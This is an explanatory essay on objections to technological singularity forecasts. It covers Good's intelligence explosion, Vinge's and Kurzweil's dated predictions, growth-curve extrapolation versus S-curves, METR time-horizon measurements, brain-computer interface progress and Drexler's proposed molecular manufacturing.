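# Objections to technological singularity forecasts from technology studies and physics

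## What singularity forecasts claim and what they depend on

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology changes so fast that nobody today can foresee what life will be like afterward. Most forecasters expect it within decades, and most expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it. The idea started among mathematicians in the 1950s and 1960s, was taken up in science fiction, and reached a wide audience through the books of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Physicists and chemists have criticized the machinery these forecasts rely on, while philosophers and sociologists have criticized the growth curves and asked how the predictions affect the people who fund and carry out research.

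### The forecasts and their dates

The term "singularity" goes back to a conversation between the mathematician John von Neumann and his friend Stanislaw Ulam. After von Neumann died in 1957, Ulam recalled that they had discussed how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam's sentence does not refer to thinking machines. Adam Becker points out in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his critical history *More Everything Forever* (2025), that von Neumann never wrote about the idea.

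In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) argued that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good called this an intelligence explosion, and the term now covers any rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability that starts once AI can improve AI. The argument does not depend on a hardware trend or a particular growth rate.

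Good's predicted dates proved wrong. According to Becker, Good thought in 1962 that a computer able to design a better computer was likely by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Three years later, he judged it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. His expectation that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has held up better, since AI companies now build artificial neural networks.

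Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the singularity its modern meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for three decades, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could happen in four ways. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and he based his dates largely on how steadily hardware had improved over the preceding decades.

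Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong, which too few writers on the singularity do. He reported a 1992 workshop whose participants disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of the brain's power. Most expected hardware to catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people supposed, which could leave machines ten orders of magnitude short. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware performance might start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. There would be some very powerful computers, but none would become aware.

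Kurzweil's version, the most elaborate, rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, claimed that the rate of progress doubles about every decade. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a rate that doubles ten times ends up about a thousand times higher, and summing over the century gives around 15,000 years. The forecast depends on whether "the rate of progress" is something that can be measured and can double.

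Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, conversing by text so well that people could not tell it from a human, and that the singularity would follow around 2045. He first published the 2029 date in 1999 and repeated it in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He based the 2045 date on computing capacity. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), an article for the magazine The Futurist, he put one human brain at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second and all human brains together at about 10<sup>26</sup>. He then extended the curve for computing until the new capacity produced in a single year was a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by the forecasting group AI Impacts, he considered the early 2030s but rejected them because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough.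 The 2045 date therefore depends on which threshold Kurzweil chose on a hardware curve. If capacity doubles every year, a threshold a thousand times lower would bring the singularity forward by a decade.

The other ingredient came from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who in the 1980s proposed molecular manufacturing, in which computer-controlled machines position molecules to build large products. This would give intelligence a way to manipulate matter. Kurzweil predicted that devices in the 2020s could make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. His AI forecast also depended on nanotechnology. In the Futurist article he called the relation between the two technologies a chicken-and-egg question. Nanotechnology would supply the computers that human-level AI requires, along with microscopic robots to scan the brain and show how it works, while AI could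 solve nanotechnology's remaining design problems. He expected the main nanotechnological breakthroughs around 2025, a few years ahead of AI.

### Fast, unforeseeable or infinite

The word "singularity" covers rather different claims. David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of the idea, gives a useful way to separate them in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He defines a singularity hypothesis as the claim that some quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a break in human history. For Good, the quantity is machine intelligence, while for Kurzweil it is technological progress in general, with computing power as the best-documented case.

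They also differ about growth and about whether people can predict life after the singularity. Kurzweil predicts extremely fast growth, but he has said since 2001 that growth rates will remain finite, and in the 2024 book he calls the singularity a metaphor. Vinge emphasizes ignorance, describing the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded" because minds greater than ours will be making the decisions. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil held that people can make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, and he has made many, but by 2024 he was writing that nobody can describe that life with confidence.

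Other models use hyperbolic growth, whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In an example Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 work, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. By comparison, a quantity that grows exponentially, doubling every two years, takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Forecasters can use a hyperbolic model without believing in the infinity, to describe growth that keeps speeding up until something outside the formula stops it.

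A critic therefore has to specify which claim is the target. The objection that nothing physical becomes infinite refutes a literal reading of the hyperbolic formula, but Kurzweil can accept it. Evidence that technology in general has not sped up would badly damage the law of accelerating returns but barely affect Good's argument, in which the explosion starts only once ultraintelligent machines exist. Good's argument is more vulnerable to the objection that each improvement may be much harder to find than the one before, in which case machines could keep designing better machines and still improve only slowly. Thorstad makes this objection while granting, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence. Vinge's claim of unforeseeability is the hardest to challenge with data because so few observable predictions follow from it.

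### Four assumptions and their critics

Put together, the classic forecast of Vinge's and Kurzweil's time depends on four things:

1. Progress curves continue along their past course.
2. Computing hardware keeps improving.
3. Matter becomes programmable, so that a design can turn into an object as easily as a file turns into a printed page.
4. Society adopts the results, quickly and more or less regardless of what anyone would prefer.

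The dispute over growth curves is about extrapolation. A trend can look exponential for a long time and then flatten, and a trend in one technology may be a poor guide to another. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, objects that singularity forecasters apply the curve for computer chips to biotechnology, nanotechnology and the study of the mind.

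That curve is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, described a yearly doubling in 1965 and revised it to two years in 1975. Moore's law describes what the industry has achieved and is not a law of nature. Kurzweil's forecast does not depend on it lasting. In 2001 he expected it to end by 2019, and he argued that a new technology would then continue the growth of computing, as chips had done after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. His forecast depends instead on how much computing a dollar buys. By his 2024 count, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is a doubling about every sixteen months, slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001, which would have given a factor of more than 200,000. Critics of the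 assumption that this growth will continue cite the physics of computation and the rising cost of making better chips.

Programmable matter has drawn the most determined opposition from scientists. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical fingers could never handle reactive atoms one by one, as Drexler's machines would have to. The physicist Richard Jones thinks Drexler applied the engineering of rigid machine parts at a scale where it works badly. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who moves single atoms with scanning probes, asked how the proposed reactions would run in a laboratory.

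The forecasters have said least about society. Vinge treats adoption as close to automatic because advances in automation give such an advantage that a country which forbids them merely ensures "that someone else will get them first". Sociologists of expectations, who study how promises about a technology influence funding, research and policy, think a forecast can help cause what it predicts. Nordmann cites Moore's law as an example, which held partly because the chip industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to keep to it.

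The classic forecast needs all four assumptions, but a more modest one can drop some of them. For example, an intelligence explosion inside computers does not require molecular manufacturing.

### The IEEE Spectrum report of 2008

In June 2008, IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, published a special report on the singularity with contributions from several of these critics. The editors invited half a dozen writers to cover hardware, brains, economics, consciousness, robotics, nanotechnology and philosophy. They promised the idea "in all its loopy glory", a phrase Jones quoted in *Coming soon (or not)* (2008), a post on his blog Soft Machines. His own contribution was titled "Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture".

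Nordmann questioned whether progress has accelerated at all. He compared his own life, from 1956 on, with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and over her lifetime child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. In his own lifetime, he could point mainly to computers and to reproductive technologies such as the contraceptive pill. This comparison is a weak measurement because the result depends on which inventions one lists, and one reader replied with a very long list of changes since 1957. But Kurzweil's law has the same weakness, since somebody must decide what counts as a unit of progress. Nordmann also complained that dreams of a magical transformation distract people from the problems that existing technologies cause.

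In the comments under Jones's post, a commenter named Steven objected that critics kept attributing Kurzweil's personal views to people who do not share them. Jones replied that critics have little choice but to address a movement's most prominent spokesmen. Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, added that he and most people who call themselves singularitarians reject many of Kurzweil's ideas. He defined the singularity as smarter-than-human intelligence, much as Vinge had. He considered molecular manufacturing likely in the end but called certainty about it overconfident. Jones said his main target was the mechanical vision of nanotechnology. He conceded that he could "quite see" how someone might construct a singularity without it, though he might have other arguments against that version.

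By late 2026, leading AI laboratories publicly expect human-level AI within years, and the mechanism under discussion is mostly close to Good's, with AI doing more and more of the research that improves AI. Molecular manufacturing has little place in these timelines, though it remains in Kurzweil's, where nanotechnology now matures in the 2030s instead of the 2020s. In September 2026 the Hungarian site itmania.hu, in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia*, reported that he still holds to his other dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil on the ground that the book had anticipated nearly all of the current claims, and he likened superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. The comparison fits nanotechnology and would have fitted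 Good's forecast, but it fits Kurzweil's date for human-level AI much less well, because he has kept that date since 1999 and it is now three years away.

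## How progress curves are extrapolated and where extrapolation fails

Kurzweil gets his dates by fitting curves to past data and extending them, and his best curve is for computing. He plotted how many calculations per second 49 calculators and computers each delivered for $1,000 at constant prices, starting with the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same factor, but Kurzweil's points curved upward. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He called this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate grows exponentially.

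### The law of accelerating returns as a formula

Kurzweil explains the curve with a feedback loop. Let V be computing speed per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁W) and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to speed (dW/dt = c₂V). Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth. He then lets spending on computing grow exponentially too, so that the growth rate rises with time. (The solution printed in his essay has t² in the exponent, which is slower than a double exponential, but the formula he fits to the data is the real thing.)

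The result depends mostly on the second assumption, that a computer twice as fast adds to knowledge twice as fast, however much people already know. If the rate at which knowledge accumulates rose only with the square root of computing speed, the same loop would produce growth proportional to t² instead of exponential growth.

The formula Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century data is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10<sup>6 × 3.4<sup>(year − 1900)/100</sup> − 11</sup>

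The doubling time in this formula shrinks from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and eleven months in 2023. Kurzweil has counted sixteen-month doublings since 2005, which add up to about a twentieth of the growth the formula gives. Computing per dollar kept growing exponentially, but the growth rate stopped rising, so the returns were no longer "accelerating".

Kurzweil claims that his law of accelerating returns applies beyond computing to "all of technology", and indeed to any true evolutionary process. His 2001 essay includes charts for computer memory, DNA sequencing, communications and the number of internet hosts, but all of these measure either information or the equipment that handles it. For the rest of technology, he relies on lists of milestones.

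### Three curves that start out alike

The growth laws in this dispute differ in how fast a quantity x grows once it has reached a given size.

An exponentially growing quantity follows dx/dt = rx, which has the solution x = x₀e<sup>rt</sup>. It doubles every (ln 2)/r years and is finite at every date. Exponential growth can be slow, as in a savings account that earns 1 percent interest.

In hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = kx², and the solution is x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀), so x becomes infinite at that time. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second takes five, the third takes two and a half, and infinitely many fit into twenty years.

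*Doomsday* (1960), by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted the best-known hyperbola to estimates of world population over two millennia. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed with a little over eight billion people alive. The three were joking about the infinity, but their curve did well for a surprisingly long time. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population in 1994 was still above the curve's prediction. Yet the annual growth rate had peaked at 2.2 percent in 1963, according to Becker's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and had been falling ever since. A forecaster could have seen the turn in the growth rate within ten years, but would have missed it for thirty by watching only the total.

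Logistic growth follows the equation dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), so it slows as x approaches the ceiling K. The solution is x = K/(1 + e<sup>−r(t − t₀)</sup>), where t₀ is the date at which x reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, this is almost the same as the exponential Ke<sup>r(t − t₀)</sup>. Dividing the logistic by that exponential gives 1/(1 + e<sup>r(t − t₀)</sup>), which equals 1 − x/K. The logistic is therefore below the exponential by the fraction x/K, which is only 10 percent when x is at 10 percent of its ceiling.

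Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every two years. The table compares pure exponential growth with two logistic curves whose ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 14 | 128 | 113 | 128 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

After ten years of data, a measurement error of 5 percent would hide any difference between the three curves. Yet one would still rise about thirtyfold and another more than thirty-thousandfold. Real technology data are usually much noisier than that 5 percent.

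### Modis and the S-curve

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has made the fullest case that singularity forecasters mistake S-curves for exponentials. Kurzweil accepts that growth must stop eventually, but Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that it must stop soon. He reasons that a trend has usually reached at least 7 percent of its ceiling by the time it begins to affect society seriously, so at most a fourteenfold rise remains. He supports this with American oil production, Moore's law and world population.

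I doubt that three cases can support a general rule, and Modis chose one of the ceilings himself. For Moore's law, he constrained the curve to level off by the late 2020s and reasoned that the number of transistors on a chip would rise at most eightfold. Thorstad's figure for the best chip of 2022 is 114 billion transistors, more than thirty times the count of the Intel processor that Modis used as his latest point. The 2022 chip is two chips joined together, but half its count would still exceed his limit. Modis also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for a time at 33 percent of the population. About two-thirds of all people were online by 2024.

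In Modis's own population figures, the ceiling of a logistic curve depends heavily on the years it is fitted to. A curve fitted to the years 1900 to 2009 levels off below ten billion people. One fitted to the years 0 to 2000 levels off at 1.75 trillion, around the year 2700, with an uncertainty that Modis puts at up to 75 percent either way. The two ceilings differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The S-curve is therefore a good reason to distrust an exponential extrapolated over many decades, but it does not reliably predict when growth will end.

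### Milestones seen from the present

Kurzweil's milestone charts show how long ago each major event in the history of life and technology happened and how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall near a straight line that runs down toward the present.

It is easy to get such a line by accident. If a historian remembers one great event from a thousand years ago, one from a hundred years ago and one from ten, the gaps between them are 900 years and 90 years. Each gap is nine-tenths of the time back to the earlier event, so the points lie on a straight line. A similar historian in the year 1500 would have drawn the same line and found history speeding up toward 1500. Becker thinks Kurzweil has confused this logarithmic view of the past with an exponential trend. He lists gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease, the periodic table,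 the railroad and the telegraph among the milestones that Kurzweil left out. Kurzweil responds that he found the same trend in fifteen independent lists, but their compilers all lived at about the same time and could share the same bias.

The timelines behind Kurzweil's central chart were not all independent. Modis, who collected them, acknowledges that he added the missing dates to one, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that a third was a class assignment a biology professor had posted online. From 302 events he extracted 28 clusters, assumed that all were equally important, and defined the change each one brought as its importance divided by the time until the next. By that definition, acceleration means only that the listed events are closer together.

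Still, the milestones did allow a test. Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to them. The exponential put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with a new one every six days by 2022. The logistic put the next in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, reported that none of the five had appeared. Then Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, accepted AI as a milestone dated 2023, ten years ahead of his logistic forecast, and moved the following one to about 2050. One milestone where the exponential required five is a bad result for the exponential. It would be a worse one if somebody other than Modis had done the counting. (His latest data set includes 25 milestones supplied by ChatGPT, which he checked and edited.)

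Nordmann's comparison of his own lifetime with his grandmother's is also a milestone list, but it has the opposite result. The Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?*, a reply from the organization Drexler co-founded to promote nanotechnology, concedes most of the comparison. It agrees that middle-class life in the 1950s was about as comfortable as life today, but argues that science kept advancing while public opposition held back applications such as nuclear power, so unused knowledge built up. That may be true, but it is an awkward defense of Kurzweil, because a law about technology as a whole has to cover the technologies that people resist.

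### When one S-curve follows another

Kurzweil replies that his forecast already accounts for the S-curve objection. Each computing technology follows an S-curve, and when one nears its limit, another takes over. The mathematics is sound. If S-curves start at regular intervals and each has a ceiling ten times higher than the last, their sum follows an exponential with small ripples.

Successive technologies sustain the overall growth only if each arrives on schedule and has a high enough ceiling. Becker offers human speed as a counterexample. For thousands of years, the fastest a person could travel was about 35 miles an hour, on a horse. Trains, cars, airplanes and rockets then raised the record in turn, much as Kurzweil's pattern requires, until the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles an hour on 26 May 1969. That record stood for more than half a century because no new technology made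 going faster cheap. Someone extrapolating speed in 1969 could have cited a longer run of successive technologies than Kurzweil could for computing.

Modis adds that a series of S-curves often forms one large S-curve, as with the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries. Kurzweil answers that the resources behind technological evolution are "relatively unbounded" and that physical limits will not matter in this century. Whether growth levels off depends on what physics allows and what new hardware costs to develop, and neither man can determine that from the shape of past curves. Kurzweil was right that computing per dollar would keep growing but mostly wrong about how, since he expected carbon nanotube circuits to replace flat silicon chips and they have not.

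### Exponential inputs and linear gains

Even if computing keeps growing exponentially, machine intelligence might still improve slowly. In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten gave chess as an example. Computing capacity and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially for more than thirty years, while the strength of the best programs, measured in Elo points, rose in a nearly straight line.

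Felten considers the possibility that designing better machines is like playing better chess. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its logarithm instead of to intelligence itself. Over time T, it would grow roughly as T log T, only slightly faster than linearly, so machines would keep improving themselves forever without an explosion. He finds this plausible for machine design but says nobody can know for sure.

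The chess argument shows that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. It is weaker evidence about how fast intelligence grows, because the apparent growth rate depends on the scale used. A player 100 Elo points ahead wins 64 percent of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a 200-point lead gives odds of about 3.2 to 1. Linear growth in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Both descriptions are correct, and chess gives no reason to treat either as the true scale of intelligence.

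Thorstad uses the same kind of evidence, citing a 2022 survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. He adds two other objections. The first is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The second is that bottlenecks limit overall speed. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.

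Thorstad mainly argues against the philosopher David Chalmers, who defended the singularity in 2010 with the premise that whenever a designer becomes more intelligent, its ability to design intelligent systems improves in the same proportion. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important, even though Turing was not much more intelligent. Thorstad replies that this single case comes from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available, and cannot show that the premise will hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

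I think he is right about that. He establishes a burden of proof, but his objections do not give a date or a level at which progress stops. Falling research productivity slows a field only if research effort does not grow fast enough to compensate, and AI researchers might increase that effort a great deal.

### Nordmann's brain-computer example

Nordmann's favorite example of bad extrapolation was the link between brain and computer. In 2002, people could use such a link to send a computer 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40 bits, or five letters, a minute. The argument was that if this growth continued, such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that users had to concentrate so hard to send each bit that the method was far more tedious than talking. A true link to the mind would require much better knowledge of how thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

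Nordmann did not notice that neither exponential nor linear extrapolation from the two data points gives the forecast date of 2020. At his rate of eight bits per letter, someone speaking 150 five-letter words a minute produces 6,000 bits a minute. A twentyfold gain every four years would have reached that rate by about 2013, while a straight line would have given only about 170 bits a minute by 2020. Reaching 6,000 bits a minute in 2020 would require the rate to double about every two years, which is the pace of Moore's law. This tends to support Nordmann's complaint that people were applying the curve for chips elsewhere.

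The forecast did not come true by its predicted date. In 2021, a group at Stanford reported that a paralyzed man could produce 90 characters a minute by imagining that he was writing by hand, about an eighth of the speed of speech. Two years later, Francis Willett and colleagues, also at Stanford, decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute from electrodes implanted in the brain of a woman with the nerve disease ALS, and Sean Metzger and colleagues in San Francisco reached 78 words a minute with a woman paralyzed by a stroke. Both systems got about one word in four wrong when they used a large vocabulary. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, decoded 97.5 percent of words correctly for a man with ALS, who used the system to converse at about 32 words a minute.

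On Nordmann's scale, 78 words a minute is about 3,100 bits a minute, which works out to a doubling every two years and eight months since 2006. Three years after the predicted date, the links ran at half the speed of speech, with many errors. The forecast failed, but it was much closer to the truth than Nordmann's mockery suggests.

Nordmann's objection about concentration applied to one method, not the whole field. The patients in the speech studies simply try to talk, and the computer decodes the commands the brain sends to the lips, tongue and larynx. Engineers got around the limit by changing the method, as Kurzweil says they do. Nordmann was right that such devices would not read thoughts, since these decoders depend on the movements a person attempts. They also require brain surgery, which few people have had. Progress without surgery has been poor. Becker writes that the best noninvasive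 scans of living human brains in 2024 had hardly better resolution than those of 2000, though Kurzweil had reported in 2005 that resolution was doubling every year. Kurzweil blames safety concerns for the delay.

### Kurzweil's record

In 2010, Kurzweil scored his own predictions for 2009 and counted 127 of 147 (86 percent) as correct, including twelve he called "essentially" correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, later had volunteers grade the predictions on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated about half of the predictions for 2009 as right and half as wrong, and more than half of those for 2019 as plainly false.

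Part of the gap comes from how much credit graders give for technologies that exist but that few people use. Some of the predictions fail even under generous grading. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 computers would disappear and that eyeglasses and contact lenses would project displays directly onto our retinas. In 2009, he also said that by 2024 technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty.

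His forecasts were good on hardware and what machines can do with it, but poor on bodies, brains and consumer habits. He said in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. He expected supercomputers to reach his estimate of the brain's capacity, 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, by 2010, and they reached it about three years late. This record is roughly what one would expect if the exponential trend in computing is real but does not extend to all of technology.

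### What measured AI progress shows

Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of machine intelligence that grew exponentially. There is now a candidate in the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mainly software tasks and runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time a task takes a person, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%.

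*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, an online review of METR's work, reports that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, both released in 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, which means it doubles roughly every three and a half months. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the total.

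Others think the slowdown has already started. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves to METR's data and forecasts a plateau in the near future. It separates progress in base models from progress in reasoning, the training that teaches models to work through a problem at length. Base models passed their point of fastest growth in September 2024, just as the first reasoning model came out, and reasoning was due to pass its own soon. This is Kurzweil's pattern of one S-curve taking over from another. The plateau follows only if there is no third curve, and the data cannot show whether there will be one. The ceiling of the reasoning curve is also very uncertain because the curve has not yet reached its midpoint, the same difficulty shown in the table above.

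The measure itself also has problems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which changed the estimates for existing models somewhat. Thirty-one tasks are still few for judging models whose horizons run to many hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes a chart that ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, proposes new estimates, and questions how useful time horizons are as a measure of capability. METR's curves also share the scale problem that affected Felten's argument, because they plot the logarithm of task length, which makes a steady doubling look like a straight line.

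By METR's figures, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled faster after 2024 than before, so the claim that AI progress was slowing in 2025 looks wrong for these tasks. A change of scale can make exponential growth look linear, but it cannot make the doubling time longer. The speedup is much weaker support for Kurzweil's forecasts about drugs, aircraft or nanotechnology, where nobody has measured a comparable one.

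## How molecular manufacturing is supposed to work, and Smalley's objections

Nobody has built a machine that does molecular manufacturing, so there is no progress curve to extrapolate. Drexler argues for it by designing the machine on paper from known physics and chemistry and calculating that it would work. He presented the argument for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the technical version in *Nanosystems* (1992), which starts with the physics of small moving parts and ends with the layout of a whole factory.

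### Building with positioned molecules

Chemists usually mix reactants in a liquid. The molecules collide at random, and the chemist relies on some sites being more reactive than others to get the right product. In mechanosynthesis, a machine would control which molecules meet and exactly where. Drexler called this hypothetical machine an assembler and compared it to a factory robot. The assembler's arm would be about 100 nanometers long (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter) and contain some four million atoms.

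*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a survey by Freitas and Merkle, who have extended Drexler's work, quotes his description of the working cycle. The arm grips a molecular tool carrying a few reactive atoms. A computer steers the tool to a chosen spot on the workpiece and presses it there until the atoms bond. The arm then draws the spent tool back through its hollow center, takes a fresh one and moves along by a few atom-widths. Drexler expected about a million of these operations a second. A human ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins in a cell, adds only about two amino acids a second, according to Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022).

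The cycle works only if the atoms leave the tool and stay on the workpiece. A drawing by Drexler in *Nanotechnology* (Baum 2003), a Chemical & Engineering News feature, shows one way to do this. The tool ends in a carbon atom that is attached by a double bond and still has electrons free to react. The machine pushes this atom into a strained bond on the workpiece, where it sticks. Twisting the tool 90 degrees breaks one half of the double bond and pulling breaks the other, so the carbon stays on the workpiece.

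Larger machines then put the pieces together. In the 1992 design, sorting mechanisms pick small organic molecules out of a liquid and pass them to "mills", in which belts and rollers press tools against workpieces to repeat the same reaction. The mills make blocks up to about a micrometer (a thousandth of a millimeter) across. Progressively larger robot arms join these into bigger and bigger blocks, and after ten stages the system delivers a product weighing about a kilogram. The whole process takes about an hour. Drexler used mills for the early stages because a machine that does only one thing can be simpler and faster than an arm. J. Storrs Hall, another supporter, guesses in *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems* that a mill would be ten times less complex.

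### Diamond parts in a sealed chamber

Drexler wanted to make most parts from diamondoid (stiff, diamond-like materials). One reason is that heat keeps all atoms shaking, so an arm must be very stiff to hold its tip in place, and diamond is the stiffest material available, as MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains.

The other reason is that the shapes of stiff parts are easier to calculate. Drexler writes in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (2013) that small errors in a simulation hardly change the predicted shape of a rigid structure, whereas the shape of a protein depends on a delicate balance of forces. He also says that rigid structures will be among the hardest to synthesize. With present methods, he writes, researchers have to choose between designs they can model reliably and designs a laboratory could aim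 to build. Drexler chose designs he could model, but his critics, who mostly made molecules for a living, kept asking about ones a laboratory could aim to build.

The chamber must be sealed because a tool reactive enough to bond to diamond would also react with water, oxygen and most other stray molecules. Freitas and Merkle describe the smallest version in *Nanosystems*, which has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, with an inert workspace inside. Drexler would tolerate one error in 100 million operations for this device. If each operation adds one atom, about one copy in five would contain a mistake. He expected mature systems to make one error in 10<sup>15</sup> operations, which would still leave some 50 billion misplaced atoms in a kilogram of diamond. Large products would therefore need spare parts and some tolerance for faults.

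### The arithmetic of one atom at a time

Everyday objects contain far too many atoms for a single machine to assemble one by one. *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture* (Jones, 2008) uses the example of a replacement pancreas. A human cell has about 10<sup>14</sup> atoms, and a pancreas has at least 80 billion cells. A scanning tunneling microscope (STM) uses a tiny electric current between a probe and a surface to image and move single atoms. If it could place ten atoms a second, it would need 10<sup>13</sup> seconds, or about 300,000 years, to build one cell.

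| Object | Atoms | One probe at 10 atoms a second | One arm at a million atoms a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cell | 10<sup>14</sup> | 300,000 years | 3 years |
| Pancreas | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> years | 250 billion years |
| Kilogram of diamond | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> years | 1.6 trillion years |

Making the kilogram of diamond in an hour would take about 14 million billion arms working at once. Even if each arm and its supports contained ten million atoms, together they would weigh less than three grams.

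Small machines also work faster. If moving parts travel at the same speed whatever their size, an arm a millionth as long finishes each movement in a millionth of the time. Drexler concludes that a kilogram of nanoscale machinery could process about a million times as much material as a kilogram of ordinary machinery. The final stage, which handles large parts, would still run at the pace of an ordinary factory and limit the output of the whole system.

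### Replicators and the nanofactory

Nobody could build 14 million billion arms by hand, so Drexler wanted assemblers to build more assemblers, an approach called exponential manufacturing. In *Engines of Creation* he estimated that a self-copying machine, with several arms, a computer and a tape of instructions, would need less than 150 million atoms. He then assumed a billion to be safe, in a passage Freitas and Merkle quote. Placing a million atoms a second, such a machine would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. If every copy did the same, the number of machines would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching 68 billion. After fifteen hours there would be more than enough to make a kilogram of diamond an hour, and they could switch from copying themselves to making products.

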